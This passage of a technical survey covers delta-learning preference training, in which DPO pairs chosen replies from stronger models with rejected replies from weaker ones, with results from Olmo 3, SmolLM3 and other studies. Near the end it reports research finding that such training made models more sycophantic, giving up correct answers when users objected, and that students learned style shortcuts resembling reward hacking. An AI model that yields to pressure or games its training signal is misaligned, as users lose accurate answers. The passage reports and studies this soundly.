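Geng and colleagues prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple method for sorting points into two classes. Each model is a direction in $d$-dimensional space, and its accuracy depends only on its angle to the correct direction. An accuracy of 80% corresponds to an angle of 36°, 70% to 54° and 60% to 72°.

Suppose a student has 80% accuracy and two teachers have 70% and 60%. Training the student to prefer the better teacher's labels moves it, on average, along the better teacher's direction minus the worse one's. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the angles that the student, the teacher of the chosen labels and the teacher of the rejected labels make with the correct direction. These are 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31. The difference between the teachers' directions has a component of $\alpha_c-\alpha_r=0.28$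 along the correct direction, even though both teachers are less accurate than the student.

The teachers' directions also contain errors. The student improves at first if

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)>\alpha_0\,E,$$

where $E$ measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors reinforces the student's own. The left side is about 0.10 in this example. If the teachers' errors are random, they are nearly perpendicular to the student's in a space with many dimensions. The right side is then typically about 0.01 with 2,000 dimensions, but about 0.2 with only ten. Geng and colleagues prove that at least 90% of such teacher pairs can improve the student when there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

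Training has to stop before the student also learns the teachers' errors. A more serious limitation is the assumption that the teachers' errors are unrelated to the student's, since language models learn from much of the same text and may share mistakes. Two models from one family can also differ consistently in response length or formatting, and DPO will reinforce those differences along with the useful ones.

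### Open models that use delta pairs

Hugging Face used a similar method for SmolLM3, an open model with three billion parameters that it released in the same month as Geng and colleagues' paper. *SmolLM3* (2025) reports that, for the model's reasoning mode, Hugging Face generated the chosen replies with Qwen3-32B and the rejected ones with Qwen3-0.6B. For ordinary replies, it used the Tülu 3 preference data. The loss was a variant of DPO. The slides in RLHF Book's *from research to practice* describe this as separate teams converging on a similar setup.

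The Allen Institute for AI adopted delta learning for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports using the same two Qwen3 models to make about 200,000 pairs for the reasoning version. The table shows average scores on ten benchmarks for a seven-billion-parameter development model.

| Model | Average |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (chosen replies) | 83.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B (rejected replies) | 35.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B after SFT | 70.3 |
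| After further imitation of the chosen replies | 64.5 |
| After DPO on the pairs | 72.9 |

Here Qwen3-32B, which wrote the chosen replies, was much stronger than the student, but imitating it lowered the student's score on every benchmark. The Olmo team suggests that the SFT data, more than two million examples, already included better replies than Qwen3-32B's. DPO could still use the contrast with Qwen3-0.6B's replies, although it lowered the score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, from 79.7 to 75.2.

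DPO's advantage lasted through the next stage, reinforcement learning with mostly checkable rewards. In single runs, this training raised the score of the model trained only with SFT from 70.1 to 71.9, and that of the model trained with both SFT and DPO from 72.7 to 74.1.

For the ordinary chat version, DPO worked best with a combination of delta pairs and pairs judged by GPT-4.1. It raised the average score from 51.9 to 57.6 with delta pairs alone, to 57.4 with judged pairs alone, and to 60.4 with both. About 70% of the combination's gain over delta pairs alone came from one reasoning benchmark, BigBench-Hard, so the advantage was less general than it appears from the average.

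For the judged pairs, updating the judge and the pool of models at first gave no improvement over the older Olmo 2 data, probably because nearly all the replies were good. The team then included replies from weak models in every set and used the lowest-scored reply as the rejected one, which raised the average from 55.4 to 57.4. In both kinds of data, the preferred replies also tended to be longer, so the team kept only conversational pairs whose replies differed by no more than 100 tokens.

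*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes how other developers reused the Olmo reasoning pairs to train a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. At first, DPO left the model less accurate than it had been after SFT, although the same recipe had not done this to an ordinary model. DPO improved the replies after the developers switched off the mechanisms that spread work evenly among the model's parts. A recipe may therefore need adjusting for a new starting model even when the data are sound.

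*Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou et al., 2026) tested the idea on another reasoning model, Nemotron-8B. Training it to imitate solutions from s1-7B, a weaker model, made it worse at mathematics, but DPO with s1-7B's solutions preferred to s1-3B's made it better. DPO on solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, with a program checking the answers, gave similar results. Replacing s1-7B with stronger models made little difference in mathematics but steadily improved performance in science and coding, which were not in the training data.

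In one control, Lee, Zhou and colleagues paired solutions from a single model in all four combinations of right and wrong answers. The average in mathematics rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, even when they trained the model to prefer a wrong answer to a right one. They infer that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the final answer. The gain is hard to explain this way, because preferring wrong answers should not, on average, have meant preferring better reasoning. Some of the gain may have had nothing to do with which solution they labelled as better.

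### Shortcuts and unwanted habits

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found that a single pair of models can be a poor source of preference data. They took a preference dataset made for a small Olmo 2 model, with replies from many models and labels from a judge, and replaced the replies with those of one larger and one smaller model. The original data improved all six other starting models they tested, on average. With pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, three of the six got worse, and the rest stayed about the same or gained much less. The small Olmo 2 model gained 4.8 points from the original data and lost 0.14 on average with data from single model pairs.

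They argue that a single pair gives the student easy shortcuts. Suppose the larger model uses some feature of style in a share $p_c$ of its replies and the smaller model in a share $p_r$. Someone who guessed the chosen reply from that feature alone, and tossed a coin when both or neither had it, would be right with probability

$$\frac12+\frac12\,|p_c-p_r|.$$

If the larger model uses bold text in 80% of its replies and the smaller one in 30%, the guess is right 75% of the time. More prompts don't help, because the difference between the models stays the same. With many models, the one that uses more bold text is sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected, so the shortcut becomes less reliable.

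The chosen reply was longer in 82% of the pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B. In one dataset, formatting alone perfectly separated the two models' replies to school mathematics problems. The students also learned to rank single-model pairs much more accurately than the original pairs, but without a matching gain on the benchmarks. This looks like reward hacking, although Curci and colleagues did not remove the shortcuts to test whether they caused the poor results.

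Using nine models without a judge helped somewhat. The researchers ranked the models by benchmark score and always chose the reply from the higher-ranked one. Three of four starting models did better than with single pairs. Gemma 2 2B, for example, gained 2.0 points instead of 0.8. The results were still well below those with judged data.

This conflicts with Geng and colleagues' finding that a single pair of models matched the original data for a larger Olmo 2 model. Their pair was Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B, which Curci and colleagues did not try, and the two studies also trained different students. The safest conclusion is that some pairs of models work well and others don't, and that a difference in size alone doesn't predict which.

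Training on preference pairs can also make a model more sycophantic. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected. Olmo 3 7B did so 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. Training only on the delta pairs raised the rate to 35%, and reversing their labels reduced it to 0.6%. Pairs judged by a GPT model caused less than half of the increase from the full dataset.

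Almost none of the training data showed a user objecting to a correct answer. But in the same test, Qwen3-32B, which wrote the chosen replies, gave in to such objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones. Across 15 pairs of models, the ratio between the two models' rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the students' rates. Six other contrastive objectives had at least as strong an effect as DPO, while imitating the chosen replies produced less than half of DPO's increase. As with the bold headings, the tendency grew because it was stronger in the model that wrote the chosen replies. Reading individual pairs of replies would not have revealed the problem, so developers need to test the trained model for it.

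### Where the two findings fit together

Most of the apparent disagreement between Sharma and colleagues and Geng and colleagues comes from the student models' earlier training. Sharma and colleagues began with pretrained models, which had a lot to learn from GPT-4's replies. Geng and colleagues began with a model that had already learned from human writing and GPT-4o's replies. They too found that imitating a stronger teacher improved the student, and that the improvement grew with the teacher's strength. But for their student, DPO with chosen replies from a 3B model worked better than imitating a 72B model.

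Imitation helps when the teacher's replies improve on what the student has already learned to write, and a higher-scoring teacher doesn't guarantee that. In the Olmo 3 experiment, Qwen3-32B outscored the student by almost 13 points, yet training on its replies did harm, probably because the student had already seen better ones. When the teacher's replies no longer offer an improvement, preference pairs can still help, provided that the chosen and rejected replies differ in a useful way and not mostly in style. The checklist experiments with Qwen2.5-7B fit this account. Imitation harmed the version that could already follow instructions, but it beat checklist training on one of the main tests when applied to the pretrained version.

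One remaining conflict is that Sharma and colleagues' student models gained little from DPO after imitating GPT-4, while Tülu-3-8B-SFT's AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 12.2 to 36.1 with the best small pair. Tülu's low starting score may have left more room for improvement, and its preference data covered about six times as many prompts. A direct test would be to give one pretrained model increasing amounts of imitation training and run DPO on the same preference pairs at each stage. If this account is right, the benefit of further imitation should shrink sooner than the benefit of DPO.
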